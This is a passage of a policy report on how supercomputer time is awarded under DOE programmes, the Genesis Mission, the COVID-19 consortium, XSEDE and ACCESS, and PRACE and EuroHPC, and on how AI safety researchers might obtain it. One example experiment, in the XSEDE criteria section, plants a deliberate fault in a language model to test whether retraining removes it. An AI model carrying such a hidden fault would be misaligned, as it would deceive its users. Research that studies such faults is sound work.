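Directors can award discretionary time without waiting for an annual deadline, so it is well suited to urgent work. In early 2020, Oak Ridge gave two researchers time on Summit, then its largest computer, to look for drugs against the new coronavirus. They simulated about 8,000 compounds to see how each might attach to the virus's spike protein, and picked out 77 for further study. They had results within weeks of scientists publishing the virus's genome.

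A small award from a director may be the easiest way for AI safety researchers to start using the department's machines. It would let a team show that its software works and let the director see whether the research is useful. A lasting programme would be hard to base on these awards, because they are short and a new director may have other interests.

Argonne also runs APEX, which gives teams applying AI to scientific problems both computer time and help from the centre's staff and postdoctoral researchers, according to the ALCF's *Allocation Programs and Awards*. A similar scheme for AI safety could help small groups that have good ideas but little experience with supercomputers.

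### Whether the Genesis Mission has changed who gets time

The Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's programme to speed up science with AI, began in November 2025 with the White House's executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). Section 3 requires the Secretary of Energy to set up an American Science and Security Platform whose resources include high-performance computing. The clause covers both the national laboratories' supercomputers and cloud computing, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission*.

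The order names six priority domains: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science, and semiconductors. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the order also gave the department 90 days to identify all the federal computing available to the mission. Officials could have used this to claim a large part of Frontier and Aurora.

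They do not seem to have done so. The DOE Office of Science keeps merit review as the method for awarding time at its computing centres in its 2027 budget request, and promises "competitive allocation" of both machines. INCITE's share has not changed, and OLCF's *DOE's INCITE program seeks proposals for 2027 to advance science and engineering* (2026) does not mention Genesis.

Instead, the department is adding machines for the mission. The first at Oak Ridge is Lux, which has more than 4,000 GPUs and opened to scientific users in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) puts Lux's capacity at 3.5 million node-hours a year, half of it reserved for Genesis research. The other half will be available to AMD, the chipmaker that developed Lux with the department, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on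 the Top500* (2026).

At about eight GPUs per node, the Genesis half is roughly 14 million GPU-hours a year. AMD lists projects on fusion power plants, AI models for materials and manufacturing, and forecasts of rivers and water supplies in the Tennessee Valley. These projects seem to have received time on Lux through Genesis rather than through INCITE or ALCC.

A separate office for AI and quantum technology (AIQ) oversees the supercomputing partnerships for Genesis, so the Genesis machines could end up with their own access rules. The DOE Office of Science's *DOE Genesis Mission Launched* (2026) includes a diagram of the mission's platform that shows allocations as one of its services, beside authentication and access control.

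Genesis may also affect the older programmes through research funding. Lockwood, a commentator on supercomputing, says the mission redirects the department's resources and notes that it began without additional money. The 2027 request would cut ASCR's computer science research from $85 million to $51 million and its applied mathematics from $75 million to $59 million, partly because some of the work would move to a department-wide AI initiative. The request would raise spending on research partnerships from $51 million to $71 million, with more AI and quantum work to support Genesis.

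ALCC applicants need a funded project and a sponsor, so if Congress agrees to these changes, more of them will probably propose projects that serve Genesis. ALCC would then award more time to the mission without changing its criteria. In the same way, a funder that wanted AI safety research on these machines could begin by paying for good projects and finding them sponsors in the department.

### The COVID-19 consortium

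The White House, the Department of Energy, the NSF and IBM created the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium in about a week in March 2020. They asked owners of large computers to donate computing time. The first members included the department's laboratories, NASA, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Membership later rose to about 40, including centres in Europe and Asia.

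Each member kept control of its own computers and offered time on them, while the consortium gave researchers one place to apply.

Researchers submitted proposals of about three pages through XSEDE's website. A panel of scientists and computing specialists from the member organisations reviewed them as they arrived and usually decided within days. The panel looked for projects that could soon help against the pandemic, needed a powerful computer, and had a team and software ready to start.

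Computing specialists then matched each approved project to a machine, based on the kind of processors its software needed and which members had computing time available. Researchers did not have to know beforehand which of several dozen computers would suit them, and the chosen member helped them get started. A group at Duke University, for example, used Microsoft's cloud to simulate airflow when two patients share a ventilator.

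The consortium received roughly 200 proposals and approved about half, so relevance to the virus was not enough to win approval. Its approval rate was close to INCITE's 46 percent for new proposals in 2026, but the two rates are not strictly comparable because the consortium's applicants were not competing for a fixed number of hours on a fixed date.

The consortium's approved projects covered the structure of the virus, possible drugs, the spread of infection and patient care. In 2022, several of the organisers published a retrospective on how they created and ran the consortium and what its projects achieved. They had good reason to be proud of the speed, but they were assessing their own work, and the projects' effect on public health is much less clear.

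The advances that did most to reduce deaths, such as the vaccines and the trial that showed the value of the steroid dexamethasone, did not depend on the consortium. A simulation can suggest that a drug might work, but laboratories and hospitals still have to test it, and the consortium could not speed up the testing. Without the consortium, some of its researchers would have found computer time elsewhere, perhaps a little later. Its record is good evidence that governments and companies can hand out computing time quickly, but it provides little evidence that doing so produces the results a mission needs.

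### The plan for a National Strategic Computing Reserve

The consortium depended on volunteers and on computer owners who were willing to interrupt other work, and neither was likely to last. In October 2021, the White House published a blueprint for a permanent version, the National Strategic Computing Reserve. Computer owners and experts would agree in advance to help in an emergency, and a small permanent organisation would keep the agreements up to date. The planners compared the reserve to the merchant ships that the government can call on in wartime.

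The reserve does not appear to have come into operation. In its 2027 budget request, the DOE Office of Science describes ALCC as its mechanism for urgent national emergencies, without mentioning a separate reserve in that description. This largely returns the department's machines to the pre-pandemic arrangement, in which most mission research competed for time annually and discretionary time was available for anything that could not wait.

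The plan probably suffered because the emergency that inspired it ended. A reserve needs money and staff every year but is useful only in a crisis. It also needs the right to interrupt other people's research, since machines have little spare time when applicants request several times the available hours. The blueprint also had no obvious owner, because it relied on several departments and companies keeping their promises to one another for years.

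### Why some missions were easier to serve

COVID-19 was an unusually easy mission to allocate computing time to. Nearly everyone agreed on the goal, and the panel could recognise a relevant project from a short description. Biologists and chemists had spent years developing software to simulate proteins and drugs, and much of that software already ran on supercomputers. Because the emergency was obvious, companies donated time they would normally sell and laboratories put other work aside. Storm-surge calculations after Katrina had some of the same advantages, including a government agency that knew what it wanted to calculate.

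ALCC works without a crisis because the department owns the machines and employs the people who define the mission, so it does not have to persuade anyone else to give up hours. It can also draw on scientific communities it has long funded. For Genesis, the department avoided much of the conflict over existing hours by getting new machines, although it had to leave half of Lux to AMD.

AI safety has some of these advantages. Much of the software for training and running AI models already works on large GPU machines, so technical preparation should be less of an obstacle than it was for many older fields. The goal is less settled, however, because researchers disagree about which dangers matter most and which experiments would reduce them. A panel therefore could not screen three-page proposals as confidently as the consortium did. A safety programme would also need an organisation that regards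 the work as its own responsibility. Without one, it would have to rely on volunteers, as the consortium did, or compete for time under somebody else's mission.

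## XSEDE and ACCESS at the National Science Foundation

The National Science Foundation supports research in every discipline and does not require applicants for its computers to serve a particular mission, so an AI safety team can apply without first finding an official who wants the work done. XSEDE awarded the time until 2022, when ACCESS took over. XSEDE handled more than 400 requests each quarter, compared with the 143 proposals INCITE received for all of 2026, and XSEDE's review was more routine.

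### The committee and its meetings

In its reviewer manual, XSEDE (2019) describes a committee of about 40 volunteers. The procedures it issued a few months later give about 60, with 40 to 50 reviewers at a typical meeting. Most members worked at universities, and the rest at companies, nonprofit research organisations, federal agencies and national laboratories. They served for three years and agreed to attend at least three of the four meetings each year. XSEDE paid for their travel but not their time, and a meeting usually cost about $37,600.

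XSEDE received 200 to 250 requests for research awards each quarter, but the committee had time to discuss only 150 to 175. Staff specialists therefore reviewed the smaller requests, usually those for less than a million core-hours.

Each of the other requests went to two to four reviewers, with more for the larger ones. XSEDE tried to give no reviewer more than ten requests. Reviewers wrote their comments in advance and rated each request from excellent to reject. On Sunday evening, the reviewers of each request met for five or ten minutes to agree whether to recommend all, some or none of the requested hours. On Monday morning, the whole committee discussed the largest requests, then split into groups for the physical sciences, the life sciences and materials research. Before each session ended, members could reopen an earlier decision if they thought they had treated similar requests differently.

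XSEDE assigned requests from less common fields, such as economics, to whichever review group had room, and sometimes asked outside experts to review them. It would probably have handled AI safety proposals the same way. XSEDE was comfortable giving unfamiliar subjects to general computing experts because the committee mainly reviewed the computing. That would have worked less well for a safety team whose science nobody had yet reviewed.

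### What reviewers looked for

XSEDE judged requests for computer time on three criteria: whether the methods suited the research question, whether the planned computations were necessary and sufficient to answer it, and whether the team would use the machine efficiently.

Suppose a team wants to know whether further training removes a deliberate fault from a language model. Under the first criterion, reviewers would ask whether the team had a sound way of planting the fault and detecting it afterwards. They would judge the research plan by the number of models, their sizes and how many times the team planned to repeat each run. They would also check that the team had chosen a suitable machine and would keep its GPUs busy. Reviewers could be stricter about efficiency on a crowded machine than on one with spare capacity.

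The criteria do not cover national priorities or the relative importance of different projects. INCITE ranks proposals by their likely impact, whereas XSEDE's reviewers mostly checked whether each team needed the hours it requested.

About 70 percent of projects won some computing time, according to Boudou and McKeon's *Innovation Under Resource Constraints* (2024), and most of the rest succeeded in a later quarter. An AI safety team with a sound plan might have done better here than at INCITE, because it would not have had to persuade a panel that its question mattered more than another team's.

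### Science that a funder had already reviewed

XSEDE's rule against reviewing funded science twice covered grants from national agencies and foundations if the research had passed independent review. XSEDE still asked reviewers to check whether the request matched the grant's aims, whether the computing requested was in proportion to the funding, and whether the team had enough people to do the work. A small grant for a pilot study would therefore have poorly supported a request for tens of millions of core-hours.

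Applicants without a merit-reviewed grant could also apply, but the committee then assessed the intellectual merit of their research as well as the computing, and could reject them on either ground. An AI safety group's philanthropic grant could have counted as merit-reviewed if independent experts had reviewed the research, but probably not if the foundation's own staff had simply chosen to support it.

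ACCESS has kept this rule and added another advantage for funded researchers, who can have a separate computing project for each merit-reviewed grant. Researchers without such a grant must combine all their unfunded work into one project.

The NSF can therefore direct computing time through its research grants, much as the Department of Energy can through ALCC's sponsors. If the NSF funded more AI safety research, the computing programme would not need a safety criterion. But a good safety project without a grant would still have to convince a committee that usually reviews other subjects.

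### Scaling data and its exceptions

XSEDE could reject a request that did not describe the other computers the team could use and explain why they were not enough. It could also reject one that lacked performance and scaling data, the same kind of measurements that INCITE asks for. Reviewers used the data to check whether the team had planned runs of an efficient size and calculated its hours correctly.

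Most teams made these measurements with a startup award, a small allocation that XSEDE aimed to review within ten business days. Staff from the computing centre checked the requests, and XSEDE approved most of them. If a machine was too new to have startup awards, a team could submit measurements from a similar machine.

XSEDE also recognised that scaling data might be irrelevant to some work, such as projects that run many single-core jobs or work on cloud computers. In those cases, reviewers had to decide whether other performance data justified the request.

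Many AI safety evaluations resemble these exceptions. If each test takes three minutes on one GPU, 10,000 tests need 500 GPU-hours, and the researchers can support that figure by timing a small sample. The speed of one test on 64 GPUs is irrelevant. Such a project would have fitted XSEDE better than INCITE, because XSEDE offered smaller computers.

### Why reviewers did not know the total demand

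To keep total demand from influencing individual reviews, XSEDE withheld the figure until Sunday evening, when reviewers had finished them. A reviewer who knew that applicants had asked for three times the available time might cut every request by two thirds, and staff might then cut the same requests again.

Reviewers needed the totals on Sunday evening to suggest which projects might move to a less crowded machine. The separation was imperfect even before then, because reviewers could consider in general terms how crowded a machine was when they judged efficiency.

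XSEDE also reported the total recommended hours to the NSF as the committee's estimate of real need. If reviewers had trimmed their recommendations to fit the available capacity, the total would have shown only what the NSF already had. A safety programme could use the same method to show its funder how much good research it had to turn away.

### The formula for cutting awards

If the recommended hours still exceeded the supply after staff had moved what they could to emptier machines, they applied a formula that the NSF had approved. XSEDE gives it in this form, with simpler letters here:

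Award = [(1 − G) × N + (1 − G) × F × O] × size adjustment

N is the part of the recommended allocation backed by NSF funding, and O is the rest. G is the general cut, a number between 0 and 1. Staff used a spreadsheet to find the value of G that made all the awards fit. The size adjustment takes a larger share from large awards than from small ones. XSEDE did not apply the formula to requests about the size of a startup award.

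F is meant to give NSF-funded projects priority. XSEDE's procedures set it at 2 when G is less than one third, and at 0.5 when G is one third or more. The 2 seems to be misplaced, because the formula as printed would give projects without NSF money twice as large a share as projects with it, the opposite of XSEDE's stated policy.

The likely intention was to cut projects without NSF money twice as deeply, so that they keep 1 − 2G of their hours. This version also matches the rule for severe shortages when G is exactly one third, since a project without NSF funding keeps one third of its hours under both.

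### An illustrative cut

Suppose reviewers recommend 160 million hours but only 100 million are available. These figures and the projects below are hypothetical. If staff cut every award proportionally, each project keeps 62.5 percent (100 ÷ 160) of its recommended hours.

XSEDE's formula would share the loss differently. If half of the recommended hours belong to NSF-funded projects, and there is no size adjustment, G comes to 0.25 with the likely correction to the formula. NSF-funded projects would keep 75 percent of their 80 million hours, or 60 million, and the others would keep 50 percent of theirs, or 40 million. An AI safety team funded by a charity would lose half its time even if reviewers had rated its plan as highly as any other.

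The effect of a cut also depends on the kind of research. A team surveying how language models behave might have a recommendation for 4 million hours, enough for 200 separate runs of 20,000 hours each, and receive 2.5 million after a proportional cut. It could then complete 125 runs. If the runs are independent and similar, its margins of error would grow by about 26 percent, but the survey would still produce a result.

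The second team wants to train one model for 4 million hours and then study it. With 2.5 million hours, it can train a smaller model or stop early, but neither may answer its question if the behaviour of interest appears only in a larger or fully trained model. It could save the unfinished model and ask for more time, but XSEDE often had no hours left for supplements. The team might then have to wait for its next award, having used 2.5 million hours without finishing a model.

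XSEDE allowed exemptions, which staff considered individually. The committee could recommend one when it had already cut a request so far that it believed the team could not meet any of its scientific objectives with less. A training run that reviewers had recommended in full does not obviously meet this condition, though a sympathetic panel might have interpreted it broadly enough to apply.

INCITE's case-by-case cuts protect projects that cannot be scaled down better than XSEDE's formula did, but they give managers more discretion. Under the formula, applicants had less reason to suspect favouritism, and staff could process hundreds of awards within two weeks.

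A government could also use the formula to support a chosen subject. The NSF already makes smaller cuts to the requests of projects it has funded, and it could do the same for AI safety projects. Reviewers would judge every request as before, and no other project would lose its place entirely. The benefit would be modest, because the smaller cut would help only projects that had already passed review and would make no difference in a quarter when there was enough computer time for everyone.

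### How deep the cuts were in practice

Boudou and McKeon used XSEDE's records from 2015 to 2022 to study how computing time affects what scientists publish. The 711 projects in their main sample requested an average of 61.5 million service units, each roughly equal to a core-hour. The committee recommended an average of 41.7 million, and the projects received 35.7 million.

Reviewers therefore removed more than three times as many hours as the later cuts did. At least a quarter of the projects received everything the committee had recommended, but a tenth received 59 percent or less. The illustrative cut to 62.5 percent is severe compared with most of these, though some real projects received an even smaller share. The sample covers only projects with publications that Boudou and McKeon could identify, so it may leave out some teams whose awards were too small to lead to a publication.

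The records also support the view that the printed formula contains a mistake. Boudou and McKeon compared projects in the same field and starting year. They found that a project funded entirely by the NSF kept about 10 percentage points more of its recommended hours than one of the same size with no NSF money, and that a project recommended for ten times as many hours as another kept about 6 points less. Both differences are in the direction XSEDE intended.

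### Why ACCESS introduced tiers and credits

ACCESS replaced XSEDE in 2022. Its aims are to simplify applications, reduce the "real and perceived barriers" between researchers and computers, and serve more disciplines and kinds of institution.

Figures from XSEDE's last years suggest why it made sense for ACCESS to review small projects less closely. XSEDE's allocations group had four people, funded for the equivalent of 2.6 full-time posts, and startup requests made up a large part of the paperwork. Yet teams with the larger research awards accounted for about 95 percent of computer use, according to XSEDE. Because small projects used so little of the machines, approving them with less scrutiny risked wasting very little computer time.

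XSEDE also had a growing problem with units. By 2019 it was making awards in core-hours, node-hours, GPU-hours, gigabytes of storage and several other units, and applicants sometimes used the wrong one. Its staff had begun to plan a common measure based on cost in dollars. ACCESS instead adopted credits, which researchers can exchange for time or storage on different systems.

There are now four tiers. The limits and forms of review below come from ACCESS's *Project Types*.

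| Tier | Credit limit | Application | Review | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 400,000 | Short overview | Check of eligibility and choice of machine | Any time, usually decided within two weeks |
| Discover | 1.5 million | 1 page | Check of eligibility and choice of machine | Any time, usually decided within two weeks |
| Accelerate | 3 million | Up to 3 pages | Panel merit review | Any time, usually decided within two weeks |
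| Maximize | Awarded in units for particular machines, with no general limit | Up to 10 pages | Panel merit review | Every six months |

Maximize is slower. In one round, the deadline was 31 January 2025 and awards began on 1 April. A team that just misses a deadline waits about six months for the next one, compared with three months under XSEDE.

### What a credit buys

One credit is worth about one core-hour or one gigabyte of storage, according to ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator*. A GPU-hour takes more credits because a GPU does more computing, and the rate varies between machines. At a hypothetical rate of 60 credits per GPU-hour, the Accelerate limit of 3 million credits would provide 50,000 GPU-hours, the smallest request that UKRI accepted in its call for Isambard-AI.

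Review is lighter under ACCESS than it was under XSEDE. Two specialists used to review an XSEDE research request for a few hundred thousand core-hours. ACCESS's Discover tier now offers up to 1.5 million credits for a one-page proposal, with no panel review. This comparison slightly overstates the change, because the ACCESS limit covers the life of the project, while XSEDE awards lasted a year. Over a three-year grant, 1.5 million credits come to 500,000 a year.

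ACCESS releases up to half of a tier's credits at the start and the rest after a progress report of no more than three pages. This works well for a series of small experiments, because the first results can show whether the others are worth running, but it is awkward for a single long training run. A team that needs 2 million credits for one model would start with at most 1.5 million in the Accelerate tier and would have to report on an unfinished model to get the remainder.

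Credits also do not guarantee time on any particular machine. When a researcher exchanges them, the centre that runs the machine can approve, reduce or refuse the exchange, depending on whether the work is suitable and time is available. Under XSEDE, a shortage led to cuts for many projects at once, after a committee meeting. Under ACCESS, a busy centre can instead refuse exchanges from smaller projects. The researcher keeps the credits and can try elsewhere, but this helps little if every suitable GPU machine is full.

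The largest projects still go through a process close to the old one. ACCESS convenes a committee of volunteers, who recommend awards without considering how much computer time is available. If the recommendations greatly exceed the supply, staff apply a formula that cuts large awards more than small ones and favours projects with NSF grants. A safety team with a very large training run therefore faces much the same risk as it did under XSEDE.

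### Who can apply

ACCESS lets graduate students lead Explore and Discover projects, with guidance from an adviser. XSEDE did not let students lead research requests, and the only students it allowed to lead startup requests were those recognised by the NSF's graduate fellowship programme. The change could help a young field such as AI safety, where a student may want to try an idea before a professor has a grant for it.

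Researchers at US nonprofits and companies can also apply, but people without an institution cannot. ACCESS tightened this rule after the NSF issued new guidance on research security in July 2025, so independent AI safety researchers now need to join an eligible organisation first.

ACCESS does not support proprietary or confidential work, and it expects researchers to publish. A safety team studying a model with public weights should have no difficulty. A team would be harder to accommodate if it had promised a company to keep its weights or findings secret, or if it expected to find information too dangerous to publish.

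### How much time the new system provides

By late 2024, the largest projects were getting most of the computer time they requested. ACCESS (2024) reported that 90 Maximize projects in one round had received nearly 1.6 billion hours on conventional processors and more than 4 million GPU-hours. The average project received 90 percent of its request, and ACCESS still had computer time left to award.

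This is a marked improvement on XSEDE, where the average award in Boudou and McKeon's sample was only 58 percent of the average request. The simpler application process may explain only part of the improvement, because new computers or a fall in demand could have had the same effect. The ACCESS figures also cover only one round of the highest tier, so they do not show whether the easier tiers attracted new users or spread time among more groups. The rule that allows a separate project for each grant probably limits that spread, because researchers with several grants can get several allocations.

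The announcement also does not break down the surplus by chip type, so GPUs may have made up little of it. XSEDE's sample award letter described GPUs as particularly oversubscribed. The 90 Maximize projects together received only about one and a half times as many GPU-hours as a median INCITE award on Frontier, although the two programmes use different GPUs. The Oak Ridge team that is retraining Llama 4 Maverick has the equivalent of 3 million GPU-hours on Frontier. An AI safety project of that size would have needed nearly three quarters of all the GPU time ACCESS awarded in the round.

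## PRACE and EuroHPC in Europe

The US programmes award time on computers that one government owns or pays for. In Europe, a few countries owned the largest machines, and researchers from many other countries wanted to use them. PRACE (the Partnership for Advanced Computing in Europe) began pooling time on these machines in 2010. According to PRACE (2023), Germany contributed first, France, Italy and Spain followed, and Switzerland joined in the programme's second phase.

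The first call offered time on JUGENE, a computer at Jülich in Germany. EUbusiness' *Scientists gain access to top European supercomputer* (2010) reported that applicants submitted 68 proposals for a total of 1,870 million core-hours. The ten winning projects shared just over 320 million, about a sixth of the amount requested. The largest award that EUbusiness mentions, 63 million core-hours, went to a team at Wuppertal that studied matter in the early universe. Other winners worked on solar cells, fusion plasmas and the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

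### How PRACE reviewed a proposal

PRACE staff began with an administrative check. Giuffreda and Marsella (2019), in *PRACE Project Access*, warned applicants that a missing CV or the wrong template was enough to get a proposal rejected. PRACE accepted only civilian research and turned away proposals that another computing programme had already admitted.

Technical experts at the computing centres then decided whether the project suited the machine. Applicants had to supply performance data from that machine or a closely similar one. A project that failed the technical assessment went no further, according to Tavares, Pineda and Kennedy's *Overview of the PRACE Peer Review Process*. The centres sent their reports on the remaining projects to the scientific reviewers, who could take them into account.

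An Access Committee of scientists ran the rest of the review. Two of its members, called rapporteurs, handled each proposal. They suggested three outside reviewers, compared the reviews and agreed on a grade. Applicants had a right to reply during the evaluation and could appeal the final decision to PRACE's Board of Directors.

The full committee then met. One rapporteur presented each proposal, technical members discussed its feasibility, and the other rapporteur could suggest a different grade. If the members disagreed, they voted. They revisited similar proposals to check that their grades were consistent, then produced a single ranking across all fields.

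Giuffreda and Marsella call scientific excellence "the single decisive criterion". Reviewers considered a proposal's relevance to a subject only if the call had named one. PRACE could therefore have issued a themed call for AI safety without changing its review method, but a safety proposal in an ordinary call would have competed with proposals in astrophysics and chemistry.

Finally, a Resource Allocation Panel fitted the ranking to the available machines, and the Board of Directors confirmed the awards. The panel also took account of "agreements of PRACE partners", which Giuffreda and Marsella mention but do not explain, so it is hard to tell how closely the awards followed the ranking. In the 2019 round they describe, winners could start computing five months after the deadline.

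### Supply and demand over twelve years

PRACE held 24 regular calls. In the last one, 31 of 62 eligible proposals received time, which brought the total to 947 projects and about 35 billion core-hours, according to PRACE (2022). The average award was therefore around 37 million core-hours.

Applicants typically requested twice the available time. They requested five times as much as was available between the 10th and 13th calls, when the founding countries' first commitments were running out and they had not yet begun the second phase. PRACE noticed that researchers submitted fewer proposals in this period because they expected to lose. A funder that offers very little time for AI safety could receive few proposals for the same reason and mistake this for a lack of interest.

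Starting with the 19th call, well into its second phase, PRACE had the opposite problem. It had more hours to offer but could not award them all, because some of the new machines had unfamiliar designs and not every team had software ready for them. The gap between hours offered and hours awarded began to close only after the 21st call.

### Excellence and national return

Researchers in Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal and the UK led the ten winning projects in the first call, although only Germany had supplied a computer. Two of the leaders worked at University College London, and their projects received 41.6 million core-hours, about 13 percent of the total. These results fit HPCWorld's principle of favouring no country, and they help explain why British officials later worried that their researchers were winning more than the country had paid for. By the last call, the leaders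 of winning projects came from 13 countries.

PRACE published figures on how its awards were spread among countries, after its council unanimously agreed to release them. It used a "mixed metric" that gave 30 percent of the credit for each project to the project leader's country and split the other 70 percent equally among the participating centres, with each centre's share going to its country. In PRACE's example, a German scientist leads a project with one centre each in Germany, Spain, the UK and the US. Germany receives 30 + 70 ÷ 4 = 47.5 percent of the credit, and each of the other countries receives 17.5 percent.

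The metric does not measure how much work each centre does, and it counts two departments of one university as two centres. If a second department from the German university joined the project, Germany's credit would rise to 58 percent and the others would fall to 14 percent each, even if the research stayed the same.

PRACE also reported that 62 percent of its computing time went to projects whose leader worked in a different country from the machine. It concluded that nationality did not affect an applicant's chances, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from that figure. If five countries supplied equal amounts of time, won equal amounts, and had their projects placed on machines at random, 80 percent of the time would go to projects led from a different country. A better test would compare success rates for similarly graded proposals from applicants in host countries and in other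 countries.

The countries that owned the machines had the most power over national return, because they could decide whether to contribute again. PRACE's supply of computing time recovered only after they renewed their commitments. An AI safety programme that relied on donated computers would have the same weakness, and its donors would probably watch just as closely whose researchers benefited.

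### Exceptions to review by excellence alone

PRACE also set time aside for purposes other than supporting the best science. It reserved 0.5 percent of its time for Centres of Excellence, groups that the European Commission had selected to develop scientific software. Companies competed directly with academics until the 19th call, when PRACE gave them a separate track with priority for 10 percent of the time. Industrial use rose over the next few calls.

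PRACE opened a fast track for COVID-19 research. It received 90 proposals between March 2020 and March 2021, approved 33, and awarded more than half a billion core-hours. The approval rate was 37 percent, compared with about half at the US consortium, so PRACE's reviewers do not seem to have relaxed their standards much for the emergency.

These exceptions took up a small part of the programme, and they left the main competition as it was.

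### Who owns the time under EuroHPC

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, an EU body that the Union and its partner countries created in 2018, buys supercomputers together with the countries that host them. In 2021 it delegated proposal review to PRACE but kept the final division of hours for its own panel, as Axner describes in *PRACE & EuroHPC JU Join Forces to Enable Excellent Research on HPC*. EuroHPC took over the review as well at the end of 2022, according to its *Access to EuroHPC Systems*.

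EuroHPC deals with national return mainly through ownership. *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (Council of the European Union, 2021) makes the EU's share of a machine's time proportional to its share of the cost, up to 50 percent for the largest machines and 35 percent for mid-range ones. The host country, or the group of countries that paid with it, gets the rest. *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* (Wood, 2025) puts the budget for EuroHPC's most powerful class of machines at €567.8 million, exactly half of it from the EU.

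Suppose the EU has paid half the cost of a computer that provides 10 million node-hours a year. Researchers across Europe compete for 5 million of them, and the host country awards the other 5 million under its own rules. Finland, for example, holds a separate competition for its share of LUMI, a supercomputer in the north of the country. LUMI's *Call for proposals open for Finnish researchers* limits this competition to Finnish universities, research institutes and companies.

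This arrangement avoids some of the disputes PRACE had, because a host country gets its return before anyone has applied. But only half the machine is open to the best proposals from across Europe. The arrangement also gives each host a simple way to support AI safety, because it could reserve part of its own time without the other countries' agreement.

Some tension remains over the EU's share of computing time. EuroHPC's Governing Board has to monitor how much of that share goes to users in each country. If the Board finds an imbalance, it can shift time between categories of user or offer training to countries whose researchers have less experience. The regulation does not provide for national quotas.

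### Time for the EU's own priorities

The regulation makes peer review a "guiding principle" and lets the Governing Board set different rules for projects "considered as strategic for the Union". The Union can also ask for direct access in a health or climate emergency, or for its security and defence, and EuroHPC's director must grant it.

Destination Earth, an EU initiative to model environmental change, seems to have benefited from the exception for strategic projects. In October 2026, EuroHPC JU's *Documents* listed a board decision endorsing it to receive computing time in 2027 and 2028. The board could probably do the same for a large AI safety project without a new law, but it would first have to regard the work as strategic. Scientists who lost computing time to the project might reasonably ask why it had not gone through the usual competition.

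### Eight ways to apply

EuroHPC now has four access modes for traditional supercomputing and four for AI. The figures below come from *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers* (2025), a guide by IT4Innovations, the Czech national computing centre.

| Mode | Size of award | Length of award | What reviewers judge | Decision after deadline or application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 200–2,500 node-hours | 2–3 months | Technical feasibility | 2 weeks |
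| Development | 800–4,500 node-hours | 6–12 months | Technical feasibility | 2 weeks |
| Regular | 20,000–1.8 million node-hours | 12 months | Feasibility and scientific criteria | 4 months |
| Extreme Scale | 100,000–3 million node-hours | 12 months | Feasibility and scientific criteria | 6 months |
| AI for Science | 20,000–90,000 node-hours | 6 months | Feasibility and scientific criteria | 1 month |
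| AI Playground | 5,000 GPU-hours | 1–3 months | Technical feasibility | 2 working days |
| AI Fast Lane | 10,000–50,000 GPU-hours | 1–3 months | Technical feasibility | 4 working days |
| AI Large Scale | 50,000–2.4 million GPU-hours | 3, 6 or 12 months | Feasibility, innovation and impact | 2 weeks |

By late 2025, EuroHPC had awarded about 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects. PRACE's project total counts only its large awards, so it is not comparable with EuroHPC's, which is more than twice as high and covers a much shorter period.

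### Ranking the largest proposals

Regular and Extreme Scale proposals go through a process much like PRACE's, with a technical assessment, rapporteurs and committee meetings. Extreme Scale applicants can still respond to the reviews. According to *Calls for Access & Peer-Review* (Meštrović, 2023), reviewers give up to 5 points each for excellence, for innovation and impact, and for the quality of the plan. A proposal needs at least 3 on every criterion and at least 10 in total, so one that scores 3 throughout fails. EuroHPC reserved 75 percent of the time in these modes for science, 20 percent for industry and 5 percent for public administration.

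Meštrović gave an example of how the allocation panel uses the scores. A machine has 80 million core-hours, and five projects request 200 million in total. The best proposal scores 15 and receives the 20 million it requested, and the next scores 14 and receives 60 million. The third scores 10, which is enough to pass, but it gets nothing because no hours are left. The other two score below the threshold.

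XSEDE's staff would probably have reduced all three successful requests instead. A proportional cut would have left each project with about 53 percent of its hours. EuroHPC's method is better for a single long training run if the team ranks near the top, but a lower-ranked survey of many models would do better under XSEDE's.

In the Extreme Scale round of December 2022, applicants requested 1,753 million core-hours on LUMI's GPU partition, two and a half times the 689 million on offer, and EuroHPC awarded all the available hours. On the CPU partition, applicants requested 1,071 million core-hours, and EuroHPC awarded 759 million of the 827 million available. Some of the unfunded proposals may have scored too low or been too large to fit in the remaining hours. As in the US, the shortage was worst for the chips that AI researchers need.

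### How long the largest awards take

In 2023, Meštrović reported that Extreme Scale proposals had a six-month review and two deadlines a year, and both figures are unchanged. LUMI's *EuroHPC JU Extreme Scale call open* listed the 2026 deadlines as 27 April and 19 October, but IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026* listed the first as 4 May.

The actual wait can be a little longer. EuroHPC published the board's approval of the spring round's winners on 17 November 2026, 28 or 29 weeks after the deadline, although the board may have decided earlier. EuroHPC had published the approval of the previous round's winners on 28 April 2026. Unless losing applicants had heard beforehand, they had less than a week to revise their proposals for the spring deadline, or had already missed it.

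Regular Access can also take longer than its official four months. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for Regular Access Mode* (2025) scheduled awards to start about four and a half months after the March deadline and more than five months after the September deadline. If AI safety researchers apply to study a newly released model, a newer one could easily replace it before they can begin.

### Faster access for AI research and AI companies

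EuroHPC introduced a simpler review for AI projects in 2024. Two experts read each proposal, with no panel meetings or ranking. Any proposal above the minimum score received a fixed amount of computing time, in order of arrival, until the hours ran out. EuroHPC promised the process would take a month.

In 2025 EuroHPC opened separate routes for science and for industry. According to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025), AI for Science can use up to 25 percent of EuroHPC's share of computing time, and the industrial modes can use up to 30 percent. On a machine where EuroHPC controls half the time, these limits equal 12.5 and 15 percent of the total. AI researchers are not guaranteed that much.

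AI for Science is open to universities, research institutes, public bodies, and companies that take part in EU-funded research. Applicants must work in an EU country or one associated with certain EU programmes. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) uses the same three criteria as the larger modes, with six deadlines in 2026. Proposals that pass receive computer time in the order they arrived. When little time is left, a proposal that only just passes can therefore receive it ahead of an outstanding one that arrived a day later. This saves the weeks a committee would spend ranking proposals, and it does little harm when there is enough computer time for everyone.

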